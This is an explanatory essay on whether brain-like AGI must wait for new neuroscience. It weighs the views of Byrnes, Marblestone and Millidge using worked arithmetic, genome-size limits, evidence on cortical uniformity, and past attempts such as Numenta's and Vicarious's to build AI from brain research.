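# Does building brain-like AGI have to wait for new discoveries in neuroscience?

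## What would it mean for neuroscience to be the rate-limiting step?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical computer system that could learn and do almost any intellectual work a person can, including work nobody prepared it for. Researchers disagree about exactly what would count as AGI and how it will be built. Some expect it to run on algorithms similar to those of the human brain, the only general intelligence known to exist. If they are right, the pace of neuroscience might determine when AGI arrives, or it might hardly matter. Even people who broadly agree about how the brain works disagree on this.

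### Some anatomy, and what counts as brain-like

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse when those signals add up to enough. The pulse reaches other neurons through synapses, the junctions between cells. Synapses differ in strength, and neuroscientists usually assume (though some dispute it) that learning consists mainly of changes in those strengths. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Roughly 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, according to figures collected by Beren Millidge (2022) in *The scale of the brain vs machine learning*. The cortex is the brain's folded outer sheet, and it handles much of perception, language and planning. At a thousand synapses per neuron, the low end of the usual range, it would have some 16 trillion synapses. The hypothalamus and the brainstem are far smaller and lie at the base of the brain.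 They regulate hunger, temperature and breathing, trigger reflexes, and help determine what an animal finds rewarding.

Artificial neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, descend from a drastically simplified model of neurons. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated each neuron as an on-off switch and argued that networks of these switches could perform simple logic. Quanta Magazine (2025) traces many of today's networks back to that framework. But a system descended from it can still learn quite differently from a brain. Brain-like AGI here means AGI whose main learning and decision algorithms work on the same principles as the human brain's. It doesn't have to reproduce a particular brain neuron by neuron, which would be whole-brain emulation, or have a human personality.

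It also doesn't matter whether the engineers copied the algorithms from the brain or invented them without reading any neuroscience. If the definition required copying, neuroscience would automatically be a bottleneck and there would be nothing to investigate.

### The algorithm and what it learns

"Understanding the brain" can mean two very different amounts of work. An artificial neural network shows why, because its builders know all the ingredients. They choose an architecture, which is the number of units and the pattern of connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number comparable to the strength of a synapse, and the weights usually start out random. A training signal scores the network's output, and a learning rule uses the score to make small changes to the weights. Repeating this many times produces the trained weights.

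The smallest case is a single unit with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and an output *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Call the correct answer *t*. The training signal is the error, *t* − *y*, and a classic learning rule changes each weight by

Δ*w*ᵢ = η (*t* − *y*) *x*ᵢ

where η is a small constant that sets the size of the step. Take inputs of 1 and 2, weights of 0.5 and 0.1, and a correct answer of 1.2. The unit outputs 0.7, so the error is 0.5. With η at 0.1 the weights move to 0.55 and 0.2, and the same inputs now give 0.95, which is closer.

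The rule fits on one line and stays the same whatever the unit is learning, while the weights depend entirely on the unit's training. In a network with many layers, the rule also has to identify which of billions of earlier connections caused an error at the output. This is the credit assignment problem. Engineers solve it with backpropagation, which uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to the error, layer by layer from the output backwards. How the cortex solves it is an open question. Millidge, who doubts that the cortex uses backpropagation, wrote in 2022 that "we currently have very little idea".

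A person's learned content includes the layout of their street and the grammar of their first language. The learning algorithm is the general procedure by which the brain learned these things. There may not be a single such procedure, but many people suspect there is because the cortex has a similar structure from place to place. Somebody building brain-like AGI needs the algorithm but not the content, since the machine can learn its own.

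Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research and once worked on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, argued this point in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He drew on a paper by Konrad Kording and Tim Lillicrap about what it means to understand a neural network. No one may ever be able to fully follow the internal computations of a network trained to predict something as complicated as stock prices, but one can still explain how they arose by giving the network's architecture, learning rule and training data. Marblestone wants a description of the brain at that level. Patel had a good objection, which was that people know those facts about artificial networks because they built them, not because they worked them out from the trained weights. Neuroscientists study brains that have already learned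 a great deal, and in which the learning procedure and its results are mixed together in the same tissue.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, divides the whole brain in a related way in *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), part of a series on brain-like AGI. In his account, the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless early in life and improve with experience. The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It supplies drives, reflexes and reward signals, so it provides much of what would be called the training signal in an artificial network.

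This division is by function and doesn't match some familiar groupings. For example, in *How to evolve a brain* (2022), Millidge groups the hypothalamus with the amygdala and basal ganglia as one reward-sensitive region, while Byrnes assigns the amygdala and most of the basal ganglia to the learner and the hypothalamus to the teacher.

### A test for rate-limiting

In chemistry, the rate-limiting step is the slow step that sets the pace of the whole reaction. Projects have them too. Suppose a new kitchen needs cabinets that take six weeks to arrive, wiring that takes an electrician one week, and an afternoon of fitting at the end. The electrician can work while the cabinets are on order, so the cabinets are the rate-limiting step. If they arrived in three weeks, the kitchen would be finished three weeks sooner. Doing the wiring twice as fast wouldn't change the finish date, even though the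 kitchen needs wiring.

Whether neuroscience is the rate-limiting step depends on whether brain-like AGI would arrive sooner if neuroscience went twice as fast from now on, not on how important neuroscience is.

A little arithmetic helps to keep the answers apart. Let *N* be the years neuroscience needs to supply the missing knowledge, *E* the years of engineering that follow, and *M* the years machine learning would need to reach the same algorithms alone. Brain-like AGI then arrives after

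min(*N* + *E*, *M*)

years, whichever route is shorter. Doubling the speed of neuroscience replaces *N* with *N*/2. The numbers below are invented, purely to show how the answer moves.

| *N* | *E* | *M* | Arrival now | Arrival with neuroscience twice as fast | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 30 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 12 | 11 | 1 |

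Only the top row is a clear case of neuroscience as the rate-limiting step. When *M* is 9, machine learning would finish first at the present pace, but faster neuroscience would finish before it and save two years. Faster machine learning would also save time, so neither field is the bottleneck in the strict sense.

"Twice as fast" is also ambiguous, because neuroscientists both collect and interpret data, and one may be slower than the other. If they spend eight of the ten years in the top row building microscopes and mapping tissue, and two interpreting the results, then doubling the speed of interpretation saves one year and doubling the speed of data collection saves four. If the necessary data have already been published, faster data collection saves no time. The formula is also crude because it treats the two routes as separate, when neuroscientists and AI researchers borrow from each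 other all the time. Nobody has measured *N*, *E* or *M*, and most of the disagreement is about which of them is large.

### Where the delay could lie

There are four main candidates:

- The missing piece is a theory, and papers already published contain enough to support it. Byrnes is the clearest holder of this view.
- The missing piece is data that nobody has yet collected, above all wiring maps of whole brains. Marblestone argues for this.
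- Machine learning will find the algorithm without any help from neuroscience. Millidge's 2022 analysis points this way.
- The slow part is the engineering that comes after the discovery. None of the three holds this.

Byrnes thinks researchers could plausibly reverse-engineer the learning subsystem, well enough for AGI, within a decade or two. He expects that once somebody understands the broad outline, researchers will quickly fill in the details from a backlog of some 100,000 neuroscience papers. His own work is modest evidence that existing papers support conclusions their authors haven't drawn. Marblestone credits him with assembling, from existing findings, a serious proposal for how innate rewards attach to learned concepts. Marblestone also says, in an essay for Asterisk magazine, that the proposal is not fully worked out, and that testing it without a better map of the brain would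 be a somewhat undirected search. Byrnes also thinks the timing depends on AI researchers tinkering with small experimental models, which brings him some way towards the third position.

Marblestone argues for more data because much about the brain is still unknown, such as whether the wiring between the prefrontal and auditory areas of the cortex is the same as the wiring between the prefrontal and visual areas, and how many kinds of dopamine signal there are. He told Patel that settling such questions one experiment at a time is very slow, whereas a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them, would settle many at once. His answer to the objection about staring at trained weights is that the map would put "a huge number of additional constraints" on the candidate learning algorithms researchers already have, even though it would not directly reveal the right one.

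Marblestone is confident that understanding the brain has to wait for data, but he is much less confident that AGI has to wait for it too. In the Asterisk essay he writes that modern AI has largely mastered architectures and learning rules, and that the brain's remaining surprises are in its training signals. He also told Patel that very powerful systems could probably do without most of the reward machinery in a human brain.

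Millidge was a postdoctoral researcher in computational neuroscience at Oxford and is now a cofounder of the AI company Zyphra. His 2022 post treats the brain as ten to fifteen densely connected, specialised models with the equivalent of 10 to 30 trillion weights in total. The largest language models he compared it with had about half a trillion. He estimated that training a network of the brain's size would cost $100 million to $1 billion, assuming that cost rises in proportion to the number of weights. That assumption favours a low estimate, because bigger networks generally also need more training data. He acknowledged that the field would probably need methods that learn from less data, but saw no "fundamental blockers".

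Millidge concedes in the same post that credit assignment in the brain is a mystery, so his optimism cannot depend on neuroscientists solving it. It rests on size, and that argument is weaker than it looks because two systems of the same size can learn by different principles. Millidge also warned that his figures could be off by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

Recent history gives the machine-learning view some independent support. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* recounts that a decade ago, brain-inspired recurrent networks looked like the way forward for speech and language. The field changed direction after the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, appeared in 2017. AI can therefore make large advances without new findings about the brain. The third position also requires those advances to bring AI closer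 to the brain's own algorithm, which is a separate question.

Byrnes lists the engineering that would remain after someone had a complete algorithm: writing an efficient implementation, spreading it across many chips, fixing what goes wrong, and running the training. He expects this to add "only a couple years", though he admits nobody can be sure. If it takes much longer, the situation would be something like the bottom row of the table, where faster neuroscience helps, but not by much.

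### If language models get there first

This question matters most if language models don't reach AGI first. These models learn mainly by predicting text, and their architecture draws little on the brain. If they do reach AGI first, brain-like AGI might still follow, but AI systems could by then be doing much of the research, so the current pace of human neuroscience would be a poor guide to when brain-like AGI would arrive.

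Marblestone accepts this. He told Patel that brain mapping is "not super practical and relevant" in an "AI 2027 scenario", a reference to a widely read 2025 forecast in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Byrnes expects language models to fall short of AGI, so for him the condition holds. Marblestone doesn't hold that view strongly. He finds language models "weirdly different" from what he knows of the brain, thinks there is only a modest probability that they will make other scientific research obsolete, and wants the brain maps made in case they don't.

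## How much of the brain would have to be understood?

Many neuroscientists expect that understanding the human brain will take centuries. Byrnes agrees, but he thinks that learning enough to build AGI could take far less time. His reason, given in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, is that it is often far easier to know what a circuit does for the animal than to know how its cells do it.

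Byrnes's example is a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls stomach rhythms in crabs and lobsters. Neuroscientists have its wiring diagram and have spent decades recording from it and modelling it, but they still can't fully explain how it works. (Byrnes took this from a book, *The Idea of the Brain*, and admits that he hasn't checked the references.) Yet the cluster's function is simple enough that a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code.

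Byrnes generalises from this, arguing that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, then write ordinary code that does the same thing. He is most confident about the cortex, because he thinks it has the clear job of predicting what will happen and choosing actions that bring reward. He is much less confident about the hypothalamus and brainstem, because an instinct might have helped human ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and hurt them in 499, leaving no neat explanation of what it is for.

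The stomach example makes this look easier than it is. A programmer asked to produce a rhythm can write the code easily, but one asked for something that "learns patterns and predicts well" still has to invent the method. So Byrnes has a good reason to think that researchers can ignore a lot of cell chemistry, but a weaker reason to think that little else needs to be understood. He calls his optimism a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

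### The recipe and the result

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019), a paper on artificial networks that Marblestone drew on, gives better support for the idea that relatlittle would have to be understood. Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights, or adjustable numbers. Engineers who tried to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had trouble getting below about 100,000 weights, and people couldn't make sense of those either.

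Lillicrap and Kording think a complete description of a trained brain can't be short, because what the brain knows comes from the world, which is full of arbitrary detail. An adult knows that balloons are usually rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No formula generates these facts. But the architecture, learning rule and training signal that let the brain absorb them might have a short description, so Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists to study how the brain "learns to work".

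One objection is that physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each atom, so perhaps a brain that has already learned can be summarized in a similar way. Lillicrap and Kording answer that atoms in a gas are interchangeable, while each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They allow that brains could be easier to understand than artificial networks, for instance because brains are more modular. People have since put a lot of work into understanding trained artificial networks, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results and little agreement on basic concepts. Somebody building AGI needs only the recipe for learning, so they wouldn't have to wait for that agreement.

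The argument is weak where it infers from machines to brains. An artificial network has a short recipe because people wrote it, but nothing required evolution to produce a short one. The size of the genome does limit how long the brain's recipe can be.

### What fits in a genome

Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome holds at most

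3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 750 megabytes.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, works out how much space a complete wiring list would need. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, and picking out one of them as the target of a connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. With 10¹⁴ synapses (100 trillion), the list comes to

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes.

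That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even if human DNA did nothing but list the target of each synapse, it would have room for only about 160 million synapses. Small animals don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and by the figures in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), its genome could hold a full table of their connections more than 2,000 times over.

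The human genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. Those rules could still be complicated. As plain text, the genome's 750 megabytes would fill more than a thousand novels, while a 100-line training program takes up a few kilobytes. The space available for the rules is probably well below 750 megabytes, since much of the genome is repetitive and most of its 20,000 or so genes have nothing to do with the brain. That still leaves room for an extremely complicated algorithm, or dozens of them.

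It also doesn't follow that learning sets most of the connections. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size without any learning. Zador uses the same arithmetic to argue that innate structure is important. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their own. He thinks that evolution has encoded a great deal of skill in compact wiring rules, and that most animal behaviour comes from those rules rather than from clever learning.

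Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether such packing is possible. They took a network with about 600,000 weights that reads handwritten digits, and trained a much smaller network to act as its genome by generating those weights. The small network had about 2,000 adjustable numbers, a 322-fold compression. The digit reader it produced scored 94% before any training, against 10% for guessing and 98% for a fully trained network. With 1,038-fold compression it still scored 79%. Reading digits is an easy task and these ratios are far below 600,000-fold, but the experiment undermines the inference that a small genome must produce a brain that starts out knowing nothing. On a harder set of photographs, the compressed networks also started well, but then learned no faster than networks that started from random weights.

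### Is the cortex the same all over?

The genome leaves room for many learning algorithms, so the case for a single one has to come from the cortex itself. That case goes back to Vernon Mountcastle, who recorded from single neurons in the touch area of the cat's cortex in the 1950s. He found that neurons in a vertical line through the layers responded to the same sort of stimulus. He called the group a column and later described it as an elementary unit of the entire cortex, as *The life of the cortical column* recounts. *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning* (2017) extends the idea with a model in which each column can learn complete objects on its own.

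The column hasn't held up well as a piece of anatomy. Fifty years after Mountcastle's discovery, Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams concluded that the column "may have no function". *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026) describes one problem, which is that the neurons' responses change abruptly every half millimetre or so, but stained tissue shows no boundaries there. The cortex could still run the same algorithm everywhere, because a continuous sheet can do that as well as one divided into columns. Byrnes's version of uniformity doesn't need columns. He claims only that a researcher who really understood one area of the cortex would be well on the way to understanding any other.

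Evidence for this comes from ferrets. Mriganka Sur, Anna Roe and others redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. When the animals grew up, their auditory cortex contained an orderly map of line orientations, much like the one in a normal visual cortex. In a follow-up study, ferrets that had to rely mainly on the rewired route could still tell lights from sounds. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals could no longer respond to the lights. Roe recalls in *On curiosity, neuroscience, and building interdisciplinary bridges* (2025) that the work made her think columns were "ubiquitous and adaptable".

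Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, reject the popular reading of this experiment, that any patch of cortex can take on any job. They point out that the ferrets only had to notice a light, so nobody showed that the animals used the new orientation map. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* adds that the ferrets' vision was worse than normal. But Makin and Krakauer explain the result much as the original experimenters did, by suggesting that auditory and visual cortex already had similar circuits and perform similar operations on whatever input arrives. So two critics of cortical flexibility accept something close to uniformity for the areas that first receive sensory signals. They leave open whether the experiment would have worked in the prefrontal cortex, which has a different architecture and is heavily involved in planning, an ability AGI needs as well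 as vision.

Studies of blind people are harder to interpret. In people born blind, the "visual" cortex responds to Braille and to speech, and *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals* (2025) notes that the response grows as the language gets more complex. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled the number of errors blind people made in reading Braille. The visual cortex seems to have taken on a new function, but Makin and Krakauer reply that it may have received such signals all along, with blindness only strengthening them, and that the pulses may have affected other regions too. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (2024) found that early visual areas in blind people responded to spoken words but carried little detail about their meaning. It is still unclear whether those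 areas help blind people understand words.

The visible differences between areas are evidence on the other side. In monkeys, the primary visual cortex has six sharp layers. At the front of the temporal lobe, layer 4, where much of the input from the thalamus arrives, is indistinct in some places and missing in others. Barbas, Zikopoulos and John (2022), in *The inevitable inequality of cortical columns*, describe these differences and others in neuron density and long-range wiring. They also cite a finding that signals pass through the layers in a different order when a monkey has to recall a learned pair. A single algorithm might have separate modes for perceiving and remembering, but a theory of the perceiving mode wouldn't automatically explain the other.

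Most of these differences are gradual, which Byrnes reasonably treats as evidence for a single algorithm with different settings. No series of small changes turns a program that sorts lists into one that solves logic puzzles while keeping every version in between useful. But an engineer can gradually shrink one part of an artificial network until it disappears, and the network still learns at every stage. The argument depends on visible anatomy being a good guide to the algorithm, though. Two areas with matching layers could change their synapses by different rules, and the difference wouldn't be visible in a stained slice.

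The evidence on cell types points the same way, with a similar limitation. Richard Masland once estimated that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types of cell. Recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort cells by the genes they use, show the greatest variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat a smaller set of types with modest local variations. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) conclude that the learning regions grew by copying a few modules, while the steering regions grew by adding specialised parts. The atlases support Byrnes independently, but this interpretation doesn't, because Chen and Macosko took their framework from him and he helped them write the paper. A region with few cell types could also still need a long program to reproduce what it does.

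Even Zador, who emphasises innate structure, thinks the similar wiring of visual and auditory cortex suggests a standard circuit with minor variations. Near-uniformity seems likely across sensory cortex, but the claim that it extends to the prefrontal cortex depends much more on extrapolation.

### Does most of the brain learn from scratch?

Byrnes separately argues in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026) that the learning subsystem starts out useless, meaning that its signals at first help the animal no more often than chance would. The claim covers most of the brain, since the cortex and striatum make up about 80% of its volume and the cerebellum about 10%. In his account the genome still supplies the learning algorithm, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns, so his view differs from the old idea of a blank slate.

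Byrnes's most concrete evidence is the apparently random wiring of granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, far too many for the genome to wire individually, and genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of a comparable structure. If the mixing is random, the meaning of each signal can't be built into the cells that receive the results, so they have to learn it. This argument is strong for the cerebellum, the hippocampus and the many parts of the cortex that have such cells, but it doesn't cover the rest. His biggest reason for confidence is that the hypothesis has helped him explain a wide range of facts about the brain, which is hard for others to evaluate.

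Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker disagree, because they expect the cortex to contain specialised modules that evolution has already shaped. Zador's examples of innate skills in colts and spiders seem to support them. Byrnes can answer that such skills come from the brainstem, which has its own circuits for vision and movement. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to one that makes them run. Most of Zador's examples don't show which part of the brain produces the skills.

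A better test is to look at the cortex of very young babies. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (2026) reports brain scans of more than 100 awake two-month-olds. Their high-level visual cortex already responded differently to different categories. That is earlier than a slow learner would manage, and it fits the idea that the categories are built in. But an artificial network that had learned from images organised the images in a similar way, so the babies could have learned the categories too. By Byrnes's count, a three-month-old has had 4 million waking seconds of experience. To settle the matter, researchers would have to observe the cortex doing something useful before it had any chance to learn, which is very hard because it may begin learning in the womb.

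The dispute affects the size of the task less than it seems to. If evolution gives the cortex a head start that only saves time, an engineer could use extra training instead. The head start would be essential only if the algorithm couldn't learn certain things without it.

### One algorithm, many settings or many mechanisms

In the easiest case, the whole cortex runs one algorithm with trivial variations. Neuroscientists could then study whichever cortical area and mammal were most convenient, and a good account of one small patch would be nearly enough to explain the whole cortex. Even then, there would be other algorithms to find. Byrnes expects the striatum and cerebellum to have their own, although he thinks AGI could do without the cerebellum's, since people born without a cerebellum can live independently and hold a job.

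The evidence fits better with one cortical algorithm that has many settings. Byrnes cites a 2016 study that distinguished 180 areas in the human cortex. A table of which areas send fibres to which others would have 180 × 179 = 32,220 entries. At one bit each, it would take up about 4 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of the space needed to list 100 trillion synapses. Byrnes expects engineers to copy such settings from published anatomy, but to leave many of them out because some infants recover fully from brain damage.

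Settings could cause a different kind of delay. A theorist who had the right algorithm but the wrong settings might see it fail and discard it, so the discovery would be hard to recognise even though it was small.

The task would be much larger if areas for vision, language and planning learned in fundamentally different ways. Byrnes says his view of the difficulty doesn't depend on the cortex being uniform, but by his own definition 50,000 different algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex would still count as learning from scratch, and nobody would work those out quickly. He doubts that anything like this is true, because human brains invented quantum mechanics, which was no use to any ancestor. Their learning must therefore depend on very general regularities, such as the fact that things are made of other things. This argument counts against thousands of narrow mechanisms, but it doesn't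 rule out five or six general ones that only work well together.

Marblestone replied "we don't know" when Patel asked him whether the cortex has a universal learning algorithm. He suspects that evolution gave different areas different training signals, which switch on at different stages of development. If he is right, the learning algorithm could fit on a page, but a researcher who had it would still need to know what each part of the brain is learning to do.

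## Could a theorist work out the cortical learning algorithm from papers already published?

Byrnes thinks somebody could find the cortical learning algorithm by thinking hard about what neuroscientists have already measured. Much of his argument is in *Foom and Doom 1: Brain in a Box in a Basement* (2025), a post about how sudden the arrival of powerful AI might be, and in his replies to comments on it. The account below combines these with his earlier writing.

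1. The algorithm is simple enough for people to understand and write down. It has to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to add to it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.
2. Neuroscientists have already published a vast amount about the cortex, from the wiring of its layers to the behaviour it supports. A correct theory has to fit most of these findings, so they narrow the search.
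3. What is missing is a framework that explains how the pieces work together. By Byrnes's count the cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers, and dozens of theories of what the layers do contradict one another.
4. Once somebody has the framework, the details will follow quickly. Byrnes calls the 100,000 or so existing papers a "neuroscience overhang", because engineers who get stuck could look up how the brain solves the problem.

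None of this requires understanding the whole brain. For example, an AGI doesn't need the brain's instructions for which muscles to contract in order to vomit.

Byrnes's best precedent is causal inference, the study of when data show that one thing causes another. Researchers were confused about it for decades, until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework that required no new measurements. Another of his examples, the nuclear chain reaction, fits less well. Byrnes suggests that it had to wait until physicists understood the nucleus, much as AGI may be waiting for an insight now. But the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea in 1933 and still couldn't find an element that would sustain a chain reaction until experiments revealed the fission of uranium at the end of 1938.

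### Why data need a theory

Samuel Gershman, a cognitive neuroscientist at Harvard, argues more generally that progress is limited by the theories scientists already have. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024), he argues that no scientist has an "innocent eye" that can simply look at measurements of a brain and see the principles behind them. Running the data through an analysis program first doesn't help, because somebody has to decide what the program should search for and then interpret the output.

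Gershman cites the origins of neuroscientists' best ideas as evidence. Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed to analyse communication systems, led to models of how sensory neurons encode signals economically. Statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles, led to a model of memory, and statistics led to models of how animals weigh evidence before choosing. Biologists did not invent the mathematics in any of these cases by observing neurons.

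If Gershman is right, a lab that records from twice as many neurons may just have twice as much data that it can't interpret. So his argument favours theory over data collection, but it doesn't show that the present data are good enough. Johannes Kepler needed both an idea and accurate data to work out the orbit of Mars. He didn't get the idea of an ellipse from tables of the planet's positions, since Greek geometers had studied the shape some 1,800 years earlier. But his best model with a circular orbit was wrong by up to 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full moon, and he could rule it out only because Tycho Brahe's observations were accurate to about 2 arcminutes. Older observations were often off by 10. Nobody knows whether the data in today's neuroscience papers are good enough to rule out wrong theories of the cortical learning algorithm.

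Gershman's argument also creates a difficulty for Byrnes. In all these examples the crucial idea came from outside neuroscience, so a theorist who reads only neuroscience papers may never come across the right framework. Byrnes can accept this, because he thinks the useful work comes from people who already know what good algorithms look like in general and who also know neuroscience and psychology.

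The other difficulty, which concerns the overhang, is more serious. The scientists who wrote those 100,000 papers also measured what the theories of their time made interesting. If learning depends on signals in a neuron's outer branches, thousands of papers that recorded only when the neuron fired would leave out the most important quantity, and engineers couldn't look it up there.

### Two attempts to build from the literature

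Dileep George and Jeff Hawkins have both tried to do roughly what Byrnes describes. According to the Foresight Institute's *Dileep George*, George co-founded the company Numenta, where he and Hawkins developed a theory called hierarchical temporal memory. He then co-founded another company, Vicarious.

George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, describe a method they call triangulation for deciding which findings about the brain are useful for AI. For each property of the brain, they ask whether it matches some regularity in the world and whether a program could use it to learn or reason more efficiently. If both answers are yes, they treat the property as a principle rather than an accident of biology, build it into a program, and test the program on a real task.

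Their clearest example starts with small patches in the primary visual cortex called blobs. Cells in the blobs respond mainly to surfaces, while cells between them respond mainly to edges. This is one anatomical fact among thousands, but it fits how many objects look, with surfaces that vary smoothly and then change abruptly at the outline. People can also recognise a rainbow-coloured banana or a chair made of ice the first time they see one. A program that stores shapes and surfaces separately can do the same. With 100 shapes and 100 surfaces, it has to learn 200 things, whereas a program that stored every combination would have to learn 10,000.

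George and his colleagues combined seven features of this kind in a vision program, the Recursive Cortical Network. They tested it on CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used for blocking bots. A type of CAPTCHA counts as broken if a program can solve 1% of its examples. Vicarious reported that a single version of the network solved 66.6% of one widely used type and 57% to 64% of each of three others.

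This is the best evidence that a theorist can turn existing papers into working software, since George and colleagues took the biology from published research. But their software is still far from the cortical learning algorithm, because the seven features describe how the visual cortex represents and interprets a scene, and none is a general rule for changing synapses. The network can read letters but can't plan or hold a conversation.

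In a 2003 TED talk, Hawkins made much the same complaint as Byrnes, saying that 28,000 people had attended that year's main neuroscience conference and that the field had a mountain of data but almost no theory. He later proposed a theory himself. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Jeff Hawkins: The Thousand Brains Theory of Intelligence*, he describes the cortex as about 150,000 columns, each of which learns its own models of complete objects. As a person handles a water bottle, each column receives a small part of the input and learns what to expect at each place on the bottle. Long-range connections let the columns compare their guesses until they agree on what the object is, which Hawkins calls voting. If the cap turns the wrong way, the columns' predictions fail and their models change.

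Numenta has been working on theories like this since 2005. It has published detailed models, including the 2017 model of columns, and its software has had some use in detecting anomalies in data streams. It hasn't produced a program that learns anything like the range of things a person can, and the strongest AI systems today don't use its theory. A group with the right goal and access to the literature has therefore worked for 21 years without success. That is some evidence against Byrnes, but not much, because Numenta is only one group and may have left out something essential. Hawkins says he studies only the neocortex, which is most of the cortex, while Byrnes thinks the cortex needs other regions, such as the striatum, to learn to act.

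### If the answer is in the papers, why has nobody found it?

One commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* noted that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. *Neuroscience is pre-paradigmatic. Consciousness is why* makes a related complaint, citing a 2017 analysis which found that almost none of the 100 most-cited neuroscience papers appeared after 2000. Scientists have collected far more data since then. Gershman's view would explain why the data haven't led to comparable breakthroughs, but so would the simpler view that the problem is extremely hard.

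Byrnes accepts that valuable inventions rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but he cites wheeled suitcases as one that did. He compares the search for the cortical learning algorithm to the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that carried a $1 million prize and was still unsolved when he wrote. Mathematicians' long failure didn't show that a proof was impossible, or even that it had to be complicated. The comparison fits his argument in one respect, because looking for a proof takes no new observations of the world. But it also means that a problem can stay unsolved for a very long time even when nobody is waiting for data. Riemann stated the conjecture in 1859, and mathematicians still had no proof when Byrnes wrote 166 years later.

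Another commenter replied that, until recently, few people could afford to test a theory of the cortex at full size.

The commenter estimated that a human brain does very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, which cost about $200,000 to run in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030. The expense of computing explains the failures of the last century better than recent ones. Byrnes guesses that training a brain-like AGI would take a thousandth of the computing that companies were using for language models in 2022. If so, a large company could have afforded the test by then but lacked a theory worth testing.

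The length of the wait so far is also a poor guide to how much longer it will last. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the main discoveries behind today's language models. Modern deep learning arrived in 2010, 43 years after multi-layer networks, but the transformer took only seven more years and chatbots another five. However, computing power and investment grew enormously during those twelve years, and theories of the cortex have had no comparable boost.

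### Would a correct theory already work as a program?

Byrnes argues that a correct and complete theory of the cortex could be turned into a program that sees, talks, does science and runs companies. The programs people have built from existing theories can't do any of this, so he concludes that none of those theories is both correct and complete.

A commenter objected that a human brain can't do these things either without years of upbringing. Nobody has given the existing programs a body, a childhood and adults to imitate, so their failure doesn't show that the theories behind them are wrong. Byrnes replied that the programs are so basic that even the people who wrote them consider them incomplete. He also doubts that the upbringing would be hard to provide, since deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical sign language without one to copy. He guesses that a simulated world with blocks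 to stack, plus free internet access, would probably be enough for a program with the right algorithm and reward signals.

But he agreed that a program based on a correct theory might still fail because of bugs, low speed, bad settings or poor training, and he changed his wording. The post had said that such programs "would" do what the cortex does, and it now says that the theory "could" be turned into programs that do.

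If so many things can make a correct theory look useless, as Byrnes concedes, somebody may already have published most of the right answer without anyone noticing. That would support his claim that the existing papers are sufficient, but finding the framework would no longer guarantee rapid progress, because people would have to recognise it first.

### Unreliable findings and rival theories

A theorist working from published papers also depends on their accuracy. Many findings come from a few animals in one laboratory, and nobody has repeated them. Others come from mice, cats or monkeys and may not apply to people. Byrnes thinks a patch of human cortex performs much the same calculation as a patch of rat cortex, which would address the species problem. If he is right, a finding that holds in several species is especially likely to matter. But results from rats could mislead if the parts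 of the human cortex used for planning work differently.

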